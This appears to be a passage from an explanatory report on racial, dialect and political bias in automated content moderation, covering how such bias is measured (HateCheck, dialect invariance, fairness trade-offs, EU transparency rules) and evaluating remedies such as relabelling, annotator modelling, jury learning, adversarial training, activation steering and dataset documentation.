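The suite contains the same number of template posts about each of seven groups, so it can also measure gaps in accuracy between groups. The Hatebase model classified 34.9% of the posts about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for every other group. Röttger and colleagues counted the Hatebase label "offensive" as not hateful, and the Hatebase annotators had probably used that label for much of the abuse of women. The Founta model had the same architecture but did worst on posts about disabled people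 (37.1%), which is good evidence that the training data caused the difference.

Perspective classified about 80% of the posts correctly for every group, but it flagged every reclaimed use of the n-word and the anti-gay f-word. An auditor who checked only for differences in accuracy between groups would have missed this problem.

These results date from December 2020 and January 2021, so they are now less useful than the method. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. The test posts are short, invented, in English and without any surrounding conversation. HateCheck also leaves out humour, because people disagree too much about when a joke is hateful.

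Translating the suite creates further gaps. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but drops the test for reclaimed slurs, which Perspective failed badly in English, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents for such slurs.

### Rewriting a post in another dialect

A dialect has no single term to swap, so auditors rewrite the whole post and check whether the verdict changes. *DIA-HARM*, for example, measured the loss of accuracy when a program rewrote news items in 50 dialects. Without trusted labels, an auditor can still measure how often the two versions get the same answer:

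DGI = P(label for the AAE version = label for the SAE version).

DGI stands for dialect group invariance. Its weakness is that the rewriting may have changed the meaning. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tries to separate the two causes by having a language model translate 17,479 real tweets from AAE into SAE and then back into AAE. Its conditional version of the measure is

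cDGI = P(AAE label = SAE label, given that AAE label = back-translated label).

It also counts only tweets whose back-translation sounded natural to native speakers. If the tweet and its back-translation get the same label but the SAE version gets a different one, the dialect is a more likely cause than a bad translation.

Gemma 3, one of the six models tested, gave both versions the same sentiment label 84.9% of the time. Under the stricter measure, the rate was 86.6%. The difference is within the margin of error, so translation errors don't seem to explain most of the inconsistency. The models were labeling sentiment rather than moderating content, but the same check would work for a guard model's verdicts.

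Back-translation can miss changes other than dialect. If the translator removes a swear word for the SAE version and puts one back for the AAE version, the original and back-translated texts will match, and the difference between the AAE and SAE versions will look like dialect. Harvey and colleagues found such changes in the paired tweets used for matched-guise experiments, and suggest comparing the AAE tweets with ordinary tweets by other users instead. Those are closer in formality to the AAE tweets but don't have the same content.

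Agreement is also not the same as accuracy. A detector that flagged every post would have a perfect DGI.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Suppose a moderation system handles 1,000 posts from each of two groups. In group A, 50 posts break the rules, and in group B, 100 do. In both groups, the system catches 80% of the violations and flags 2% of the permitted posts.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
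| Violating posts | 50 | 100 |
| Violating posts flagged | 40 | 80 |
| Permitted posts flagged | 19 of 950 | 18 of 900 |
| All flagged posts | 59 | 98 |
| Precision | 68% | 82% |

Permitted posts are equally likely to be flagged in either group. But 32% of the flags on group A's posts are wrong, compared with 18% for group B, so group A could complain that the system flags its posts on weaker grounds.

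Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that connects these quantities. If *p* is the base rate, the share of a group's posts that break the rules, then

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. To raise group A's precision to 82% while still catching 40 violations, the system could wrongly flag only nine of group A's permitted posts. Group A's false positive rate would then be about 0.9%, and group B, still at 2%, would have reason to complain. Catching more violations wouldn't raise precision enough, because with 19 false positives, group A would need 84 correct flags to reach 82%, and it has only 50 violations.

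The equation settled part of a dispute about COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. COMPAS's developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so ratings with the same precision for both groups had to have different error rates.

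Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone applies a threshold. They consider three conditions. Scores should be calibrated, so that in each group about 30% of the posts scoring 0.3 break the rules. Permitted posts should have the same average score in both groups, and so should violating posts.

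A short calculation shows the conflict. Let *x* be the average score of permitted posts and *y* that of violating posts. If the scores are calibrated, the average over all of a group's posts equals its base rate:

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, so *x* = (1 − *y*) × *p* / (1 − *p*).

If violating posts have an average score of 0.6 in both groups, permitted posts must average 0.021 in group A and 0.044 in group B. Both averages can match across the groups only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, with violating posts averaging 1 and permitted posts averaging 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that all three conditions can hold approximately only if one of these two cases holds approximately.

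The results don't excuse every disparity. In the invented system from the first section, one post in ten broke the rules in both SAE and AAE, so the false positive rates and precision could have been equal for the two dialects. Instead, the false positive rate was 5% for SAE and 15% for AAE, and precision was 64% and 40%. The conflict also depends on true base rates. If annotators mistake AAE for abuse, the dialect's base rate only looks higher, and a company that cited the theorem would be using biased labels to excuse the disparity.

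Where base rates differ between groups, a platform has to choose between equal false positive rates and equal precision. Equal false positive rates matter more for automatic removal, because false positives harm people who followed the rules. Precision matters more to the people who review flagged posts, since it determines how much of their time they spend on posts flagged by mistake.

### Unequal sanctions and unequal behaviour

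The worked example also shows why a count of sanctions is a poor measure of bias. The system flags 59 of group A's posts and 98 of group B's, although its error rates are the same for both groups.

The same problem affects the long debate over whether platforms discriminate against American conservatives. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarises a study in *Nature* of 9,000 Twitter users who posted election hashtags in October 2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of those who used #Trump2020 and 4.5% of those who used #VoteBidenHarris2020.

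The researchers then compared the news links that the two sides had shared before the election. Users of the Trump hashtag had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites, whether the site ratings came from eight professional fact-checkers or from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. Seven other datasets, covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023, showed a similar association between conservatism and low-quality news.

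A neutral rule against misinformation would therefore have sanctioned the Trump supporters more often. This does not show that Twitter's enforcement was neutral, and Mosleh does not claim it does. The similarity between the two ratios is suggestive, but Twitter could have suspended some of these users for other reasons. The study also rated whole websites, so a true article from an unreliable site counted against the person who shared it.

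To distinguish a biased detector from a difference in behaviour, an auditor has to examine individual posts, including ones the detector didn't flag. Suppose the detector in the worked example wrongly flagged 4% of group B's permitted posts instead of 2%. It would flag 116 posts in total. A fair detector would flag the same number if group B had 123 violations instead of 100, so the auditor couldn't distinguish the two cases from the totals. The auditor would have to draw a random sample of each group's posts, have people label them without knowing who wrote them, and compare the error rates. Swapping the names of the parties in otherwise identical posts would be a useful second test.

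An audit can miss a detector's bias if the audit's labels are biased too. For example, a detector might wrongly flag 36 of group B's 900 permitted posts, a false positive rate of 4%. If annotators with the same bias label 18 of those 36 posts as violations, the audit will count only 18 false positives among 882 permitted posts, a rate of about 2%. The detector will then appear fair if group A's rate is also 2%.

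Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used Community Notes to avoid the suspicion that fact-checkers attract. Users of X write these notes on posts they consider misleading, and X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Of 19,569 posts with a helpful note, 69.8% were by Republicans and 30.2% by Democrats, a ratio of 2.3. Republicans did not outnumber Democrats among people posting on X over the period as a whole.

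The agreement rule makes these labels harder to dismiss as partisan, and it screens out many notes. Users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, but only 13 were rated helpful. The posts are still not a random sample, because a misleading post counts as accurate if nobody writes a note about it. Like Mosleh's study, this one measures what people share and does not show whether any platform's detector makes more mistakes about one side.

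### Faulty benchmarks and guessed groups

A benchmark, a standard set of test items, can be flawed. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues examined four benchmarks of paired sentences that researchers used to measure stereotypes in language software. It was often unclear what the benchmarks measured. Some pairs contained no recognisable stereotype, and others differed in more than the group they named or compared groups that were not real alternatives. A model's preference for one sentence in such a pair may have nothing to do with prejudice.

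Those four benchmarks don't concern moderation, but tests of moderation can have the same faults. A pair such as "I hate Muslims" and "I hate Mondays" would compare a group of people with a day of the week, so a lower score for the second would be correct. HateCheck is less prone to such faults than most tests, because Röttger and colleagues defined hate speech first and had people check every post. Those precautions don't help an auditor whose platform uses a different definition.

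The group labels are often guesses too, and random mistakes in them shrink the measured gap:

measured gap = true gap × (*q*₁ + *q*₂ − 1),

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the shares of posts correctly assigned to each group. Suppose the true false positive rates are 15% for AAE and 5% for SAE. If 70% of the posts labelled AAE and 95% of those labelled SAE really are, the auditor will measure rates of 12% and 5.5%, so a gap of 10 percentage points appears as 6.5.

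Inference errors that correlate with swearing can instead make the measured gap too large. The choice of inference method can also affect measurements of political skew. Renault and colleagues got their ratio of 2.3 by combining methods of guessing a user's party. Using either of two simpler methods alone changed the size of the gap but not its direction, giving ratios of 1.7 and 2.1.

### What outsiders can see under the Digital Services Act

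The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires platforms to publish some of the information that auditors need. They must report on their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and its possible error rate. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break the figures down by official EU language.

This is more detailed than a single worldwide average, but the Act doesn't define how to calculate an error rate. A company could divide its mistakes by the number of posts it removed or by the much larger number it checked. The Act also doesn't require figures by dialect or social group. Arabic is not an official EU language, so companies need not report how well a classifier handles Palestinian or Maghrebi Arabic, even for users in Europe.

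When a platform restricts a post, it must give the user a reason. All but the smallest platforms must also send that reason, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Each entry records the kind of rule applied and whether software found the post or made the decision. Researchers can use the entries to compare how much platforms automate, but they can't check whether a decision was correct, because the database does not include the post. It also contains nothing about permitted posts that stayed up or violations the platform missed, so nobody can calculate a false positive or false negative rate from it.

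Access to internal data could fill some of these gaps. Researchers approved by a national regulator can ask a very large platform for data to study risks to society in the EU, such as threats to freedom of expression. In principle, they could request a random sample of posts with the classifier's scores and the platform's decisions, which they would need to test error rates. A company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Researchers would usually still have to infer each author's group and find people to label the posts.

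The Act also gives users at least six months to complain about a decision, and a platform may not settle the complaint by automated means alone. Platforms must report how many decisions they reverse. A high reversal rate suggests a problem, but it does not measure the overall error rate because it covers only decisions that users complained about.

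## What corrections achieve

A developer who finds a skew can change the training examples, the labels, the model or the information the model receives with each post. Studies of these remedies usually report fewer false positives. That proves little by itself, because any system can reduce false positives by flagging fewer posts.

### Fewer flags or better judgement

The invented system from the first section wrongly flags 15% of permitted AAE posts and misses 10% of violating ones. Suppose its developer subtracts the same amount from every AAE post's score until the false positive rate falls to 5%, the rate for SAE posts. If the scores of permitted and violating posts follow bell curves of the same width, the system will miss about 25% of violating AAE posts. Suppose another developer instead reaches 5% by training the model to tell friendly uses of a word from hostile ones, and the system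 misses no more abuse than before.

| AAE posts | Permitted, wrongly flagged (of 900) | Violating, missed (of 100) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 135 | 10 | 85.5% |
| Every score lowered | 45 | 25 | 93.0% |
| Better model | 45 | 10 | 94.5% |

The two corrections look equally good if the developer reports only false positives. Accuracy is hardly more helpful, because permitted posts outnumber violating ones by nine to one. When the developer lowers every score, accuracy rises by 7.5 points even though the system misses two and a half times as much abuse. The difference between the corrections is obvious only if the developer reports both the false positive and false negative rates for the group.

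Lowering the scores can still be the right decision if wrong removals do more harm than missed abuse. But some of the abuse in AAE targets other AAE speakers, so the group that benefits from the correction is also exposed to more abuse. Chance and Chang considered this risk when ShieldGemma's amended policy lowered its scores for derogatory posts as well as for posts that used reclaimed language.

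### Removing examples and changing labels

Dixon and colleagues added harmless text to a training set to weaken the link between identity terms and toxicity. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) used 86,000 tweets from the Founta set to test methods that need no new text.

Some of the methods filter the training set, on the theory that a model learns shortcuts from easy examples, such as treating every swear word as abuse. One filter, AFLite, discards the tweets that simple classifiers usually get right. Another keeps the tweets for which a model's confidence in the label stays low during training. Each filter kept a third of the tweets.

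Debiased training keeps all the tweets but pairs the main model with a second one whose only input is the suspected shortcut, such as the probability that a tweet is in AAE. Because the second model already accounts for what the shortcut can predict, training pushes the main model to learn other patterns. The developer discards the second model after training.

The researchers also tried changing the labels. They had GPT-3 translate AAE tweets into white-aligned English, assuming that a tweet and its translation should have the same label. For example, GPT-3 turned "Retweet if you fuck with this" into "Retweet if you like this", which is what the tweet means. If a tweet had a toxic label but a classifier judged its translation harmless, they changed the label to harmless. They changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets this way.

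The table shows the results in per cent. The last three columns come from tweets by people who had stated their race, and the ratio compares how often the model flagged African American and white authors.

| Training method | False positive rate, AAE tweets | F1, all tweets | Flagged, African American authors | Flagged, white authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8 | 92.3 | 12.6 | 7.2 | 1.74 |
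| Debiased training | 16.1 | 92.3 | 12.6 | 7.5 | 1.67 |
| Random third | 16.7 | 92.2 | 13.2 | 8.3 | 1.60 |
| AFLite | 16.8 | 91.9 | 11.6 | 7.3 | 1.59 |
| Hardest third | 13.7 | 92.6 | 11.7 | 6.4 | 1.84 |
| Changed labels | 12.7 | 91.6 | 10.6 | 6.9 | 1.53 |

Measured as a ratio, the racial gap narrowed no more with AFLite than with discarding two thirds of the tweets at random. Keeping only the hardest third of the tweets reduced false positives on African American English (AAE) tweets, but the ratio of flag rates between Black and white authors grew because flags fell proportionally more for white authors. Changing the labels gave the best result on both measures.

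Zhou and colleagues think the automatic methods fell short because the skew in toxicity labels comes from social attitudes. The methods had worked on datasets for other language tasks, where most of the skew came accidentally from how people had written the examples. Filtering also doesn't separate wrong labels from correct ones. It may even be more likely to keep the wrong ones, since mistaken labels tend to be hard for a model to predict.

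Debiased training had a clearer effect on tweets with swear words, where it cut the false positive rate from 64.7% to 43.7%. However, F1 on those tweets fell from 97.3% to 87.9%. Fewer false positives would raise F1 if nothing else changed, so the model must have missed more toxic tweets. Its false positive rate also rose from 10.2% to 14.0% on tweets with harmless identity terms, which the training was not meant to affect.

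The new labels may also make the model miss more abuse. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average. If the other 16% were mistakes, then at that rate about 150 of the 954 changed labels wrongly mark abuse as harmless. The main results include no false negative rate for AAE, so they don't show how much more abuse the model missed. F1 fell by 0.7 points, but the test labels have the same skew as the original training labels, so a better model could also score lower.

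Zhou and colleagues call the relabelling a proof of concept and warn against using it on a real platform, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen few varieties of AAE. They recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts as annotators instead. That should help with misunderstood words, though the results of *Annotators with Attitudes* suggest that hiring Black annotators may not be enough.

### Modelling each annotator

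Relabeling still assigns each post to a single category. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, argues that majority voting silences minority annotators by treating their disagreement as noise. Annotators of HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, agree only moderately (κ = 0.46), according to *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), so reducing their judgments to one label loses a lot of disagreement.

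Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept the individual labels. They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three annotators per post. Their model has a shared part, which turns a post into a list of numbers, and 18 small final parts, each trained to predict one annotator's answer, so it can estimate how all 18 would have labelled a new post. They used the majority of those predictions as the verdict and compared it with the majority of the real labels.

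| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 49.5% | 68.8% | 57.3% |
| One final part per annotator | 59.0% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| A separate model per annotator | 64.0% | 46.1% | 53.5% |

The new model raised F1 by about two points, with far fewer false positives but more missed hateful posts. For every 1,000 hateful posts, the standard model catches 688 and wrongly flags about 700 harmless ones. The new model catches 600 and wrongly flags about 416, so it misses 88 more hateful posts and wrongly flags roughly 285 fewer harmless ones. Raising the standard model's threshold would also have reduced false positives somewhat and increased misses, so only the modest gain in F1 suggests that the new model is better.

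The method adds little computing time. Training took 22 minutes, compared with 21 for the standard model and 158 for 18 separate models. But the method needs enough labelled posts from each annotator. On an emotion dataset with 82 annotators, many of whom had labelled few posts, the model did worse than the standard one on four of six emotions.

A more useful result for moderation is the measure of doubt that the model provides. If *y* of *n* predicted annotators would call a post hateful, the variance of their answers is

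*y*(*n* − *y*) / *n*².

The variance of the verdicts is zero if they all agree and 0.25 if they split evenly. The variance averaged 0.049 when the model was right and 0.170 when it was wrong. For false positives the average was 0.199, so a platform that sent split verdicts to human reviewers would catch many wrong flags before removing anything. The reviewers would also receive a lot of real abuse, since the average for correct flags was 0.140.

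### Choosing a jury

A platform must either remove a post or leave it up, so it eventually has to turn many judgements into one. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues did this by majority vote, which delays the problem but still lets the largest group of annotators decide. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) accepted in *Jury Learning* that someone has to choose whose judgement counts, and designed a system that makes the choice explicit.

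The training data consisted of 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280 who had also given details such as their race, gender and politics. Most had rated only about 20 comments, too few to train a separate part of the model for each person. The system instead works like a film recommendation service, combining what it has learned about the comment, the annotator and the annotator's groups to predict that person's rating, from 0 (not toxic) to 4.

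A moderator then chooses the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws 100 juries with that makeup, averages the predicted ratings in each, and takes the median of the averages. It calls the comment toxic if the median is at least 1. The jurors are simulated, so the people they represent never see the comment.

The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict. Suppose eight jurors would rate a comment 0.8 and four would rate it 1.3. The average is 0.97, so the system would label the comment not toxic. Replacing one of the eight with another juror who would rate it 1.3 raises the average to 1.01, and the label changes to toxic.

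The predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. The error fell most for Black annotators, from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given annotators' groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so most of the gain came from information about individuals. This fits evidence from annotation studies that members of a group often disagree.

In a further test, 18 volunteer moderators from Discord and Reddit chose juries, 16 of which the researchers could analyse. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that among the original annotators. The juries changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that annotators already disagreed about. Some of these changes occurred because the jury system is a different and more accurate model, not because of the moderators' choices. The 13.6% combines comments relabelled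 as toxic with comments relabelled as harmless, so it doesn't show which type of error increased.

Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a jury of racists produces a racist classifier, and that a platform could use a "jury" to avoid blame for its own policy. They argue that the platform remains responsible and should publish the composition of its juries. The method also requires annotators to disclose private facts, such as their sexual orientation, which could leak. *Beyond Majority Voting* groups annotators by how much they agree, which could make some of these disclosures unnecessary, but a platform would then find it harder to explain whose views each group represents.

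### Hiding the dialect from the model

A company that can't replace its labels can try to stop the model from using dialect as a clue. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) does this with adversarial training, which gives two parts of a system opposing objectives. An encoder turns a tweet into a list of numbers, a classifier uses the numbers to predict whether the tweet is abusive, and an adversary uses them to guess whether it is in African American English (AAE).

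Training has two phases. In the first, the encoder and classifier learn from the labelled tweets in the usual way, so the numbers contain whatever helps to predict the labels, including dialect. In the second, two steps alternate:

1. The adversary learns to guess the dialect from the encoder's numbers.
2. The encoder and classifier adjust to reduce α × (error on abuse) + (1 − α) × (distance of the adversary's guess from 0.5).

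An output of 0.5 means the adversary can't distinguish the dialects. The weight α balances detecting abuse against hiding dialect, and the researchers chose 0.05. A much larger value made the model overfit, and a value near zero ruined its ability to detect abuse.

With the Founta set, the false positive rate for abuse in AAE tweets fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, while overall accuracy dropped from 81.2% to 80.3%. With the Hatebase set, false positives for offensive language rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Xia and colleagues note that 97% of the AAE tweets in that test set had toxic labels, leaving only 49 harmless ones, so a few tweets could account for the rise. But the model also did slightly worse on 20,000 other AAE tweets (24.3%, up from 23.7%). More likely, the Hatebase set contains too little harmless AAE for any model to learn from. When nearly every AAE tweet has a toxic label, hiding the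 dialect also removes most of the information that predicts the label.

Even with the Founta set, the encoder never removed all traces of dialect. When training continued for too long, accuracy at detecting abuse also collapsed. The test on the 20,000 tweets is one-sided too, because the researchers assumed all of the tweets were harmless, so a model that flags fewer of them always looks better.

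A deeper objection to adversarial training is that it removes information about dialect, which helps readers work out what a word means. This is why annotators who knew that a tweet was in African American English (AAE) were less likely to call it offensive. A model that can't recognise AAE may stop penalising it, but it also can't learn that a word is friendly in AAE and hostile elsewhere.

### Steering towards a dialect

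Activation steering does nearly the reverse, by pushing a trained language model towards the internal state that AAE produces. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested it on six open models. As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. For each layer, the researchers subtracted the activations for the SAE version of a tweet from those for the AAE version, then averaged the differences over 7,000 pairs to get a direction, *v*.

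To choose which layers to change, they scrambled the model's input at the AAE words, restored the original activations at one layer at a time, and recorded which restorations made the model favour AAE again. They picked the four layers with the strongest effect. Whenever the steered model reads a text, the software changes the activations *h* in those layers to

*h* + β*wv*,

where *w* is larger for layers that mattered more and β sets the overall strength. The model needs no retraining.

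Given the start of a tweet in AAE and two ways to continue it, the unsteered models chose the AAE continuation between 30% and 44% of the time. Steering raised this by 18 to 24 percentage points. It barely affected their choices after SAE text, though it made Phi-3 19% worse at predicting SAE, as measured by perplexity. Three AAE speakers, who didn't know which texts came from steered models, judged the steered continuation the better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the unsteered one in 10%.

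These tests measure how models write, but a moderator has to judge posts. In the result closest to moderation, Phi-4 gave the AAE and SAE versions of a tweet the same sentiment label 74% of the time before steering and 86% after. More consistent labels would help moderation too, provided they were also correct. But if a model associates AAE with aggression, as Hofmann and colleagues found, steering it towards its AAE state might raise the toxicity scores of harmless posts. Researchers could test this by steering a guard model and measuring both error rates.

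### Supplying a community's explanations

Some mistakes happen because the model lacks knowledge that members of a community have. For *Mod-Guide* (Das, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 22 people from two minorities in Bangladesh, Hindus and the Indigenous Chakma, collected 132 examples of posts that they found insensitive but others often dismissed as harmless. They explained what was wrong with each, citing scripture, human rights documents or their own experience.

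Mod-Guide uses retrieval-augmented generation. It searches the community's examples and explanations for the two passages closest to the question about a post and adds them to the prompt GPT-4 uses to write feedback. Members can correct or extend the collection without retraining the model, and a reviewer can check which explanation the model received.

One post mocked people who want the army to leave the Chittagong Hill Tracts, where most of Bangladesh's Indigenous minorities live. GPT-4 on its own found nothing hurtful in it. When given the community's explanations, it described the post as dismissive and suggested a more respectful wording, which an expert from the Indigenous community considered more accurate. With or without the explanations, GPT-4 missed a sexual insult against Indigenous women in another post, written in abbreviated internet slang.

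The evaluation is too limited to show how well Mod-Guide would moderate. Two experts reviewed feedback on a sample of ten posts, and 15 users said which style of feedback they found most useful. The test posts were also easier than new posts would be, because they came from the same collection that the software searched, so it could look up an explanation written for the post it was judging.

Das and colleagues also tested no harmless posts and measured no error rates, which matters because their remedy, unlike most of the others, pushes a model toward flagging more posts. A model that reads explanations of why posts are hurtful may catch more abuse, but it may also flag ordinary political or religious disagreement. One test statement was that Hindus should not worship idols. A Hindu reader may find that insensitive, while a Muslim writer may regard it as a matter of faith. Mod-Guide mostly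 offers advice, so a mistake does the writer little harm. If a platform used the same verdicts to remove posts, it would have to decide how much religious criticism to allow.

### Documenting the data

Several of these remedies depend on records that many datasets lack. A developer can't model annotators if the dataset contains only the majority vote, or choose a jury if nobody recorded who the annotators were. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document describing its purpose, contents, collection method and recommended uses, just as electronic components come with datasheets. A datasheet doesn't correct bias by itself, but a newspaper could learn from it that a toxicity dataset contains almost no harmless AAE.

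Academic researchers now document much of their data. *Croissant Baker* (2026) reports that 85.7% of 497 papers accepted in 2025 for the datasets track of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had a description in Croissant, a machine-readable format. Documentation can still have gaps, however. *CroissantMiner* (2026) checked 602 dataset papers for 30 items of information and found an average of 64% of them in each paper. Nearly every paper named the dataset's creators and over 90% discussed its limitations, but fewer than a quarter reported when the data were collected or what was missing.

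Documentation rules seem to help. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) found that a growing share of dataset papers at several conferences included annotation guidelines and quality checks between 2022 and 2024. CVPR, which had the lowest share, also lacked strict documentation requirements.

Information is much scarcer for finished models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that training datasets are named for only 7.1% of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. That figure exaggerates the problem, since fewer than 8% of the models have even one "like" and many are probably experiments that nobody uses.

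The large companies matter more, and they have become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. Some of the fall may be due to new indicators and added companies, such as xAI, which scored 14. But Meta's score halved, and IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can meet nearly all the criteria. A datasheet can also be a formality. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that recent reports on language models still follow documentation templates but describe their filtering only in general terms.

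The European Union's AI Act now requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries as of 12 January 2026, none from a major company. Companies had little reason to hurry, because enforcement was not due to begin until August 2026.

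Even a complete summary would provide little information about moderation. The official template is mainly meant to help people enforce rights such as copyright. Its three sections cover the model, its data sources and how the data was processed. A company could probably fill in all three without disclosing who labelled its safety data or how much AAE its filters removed.
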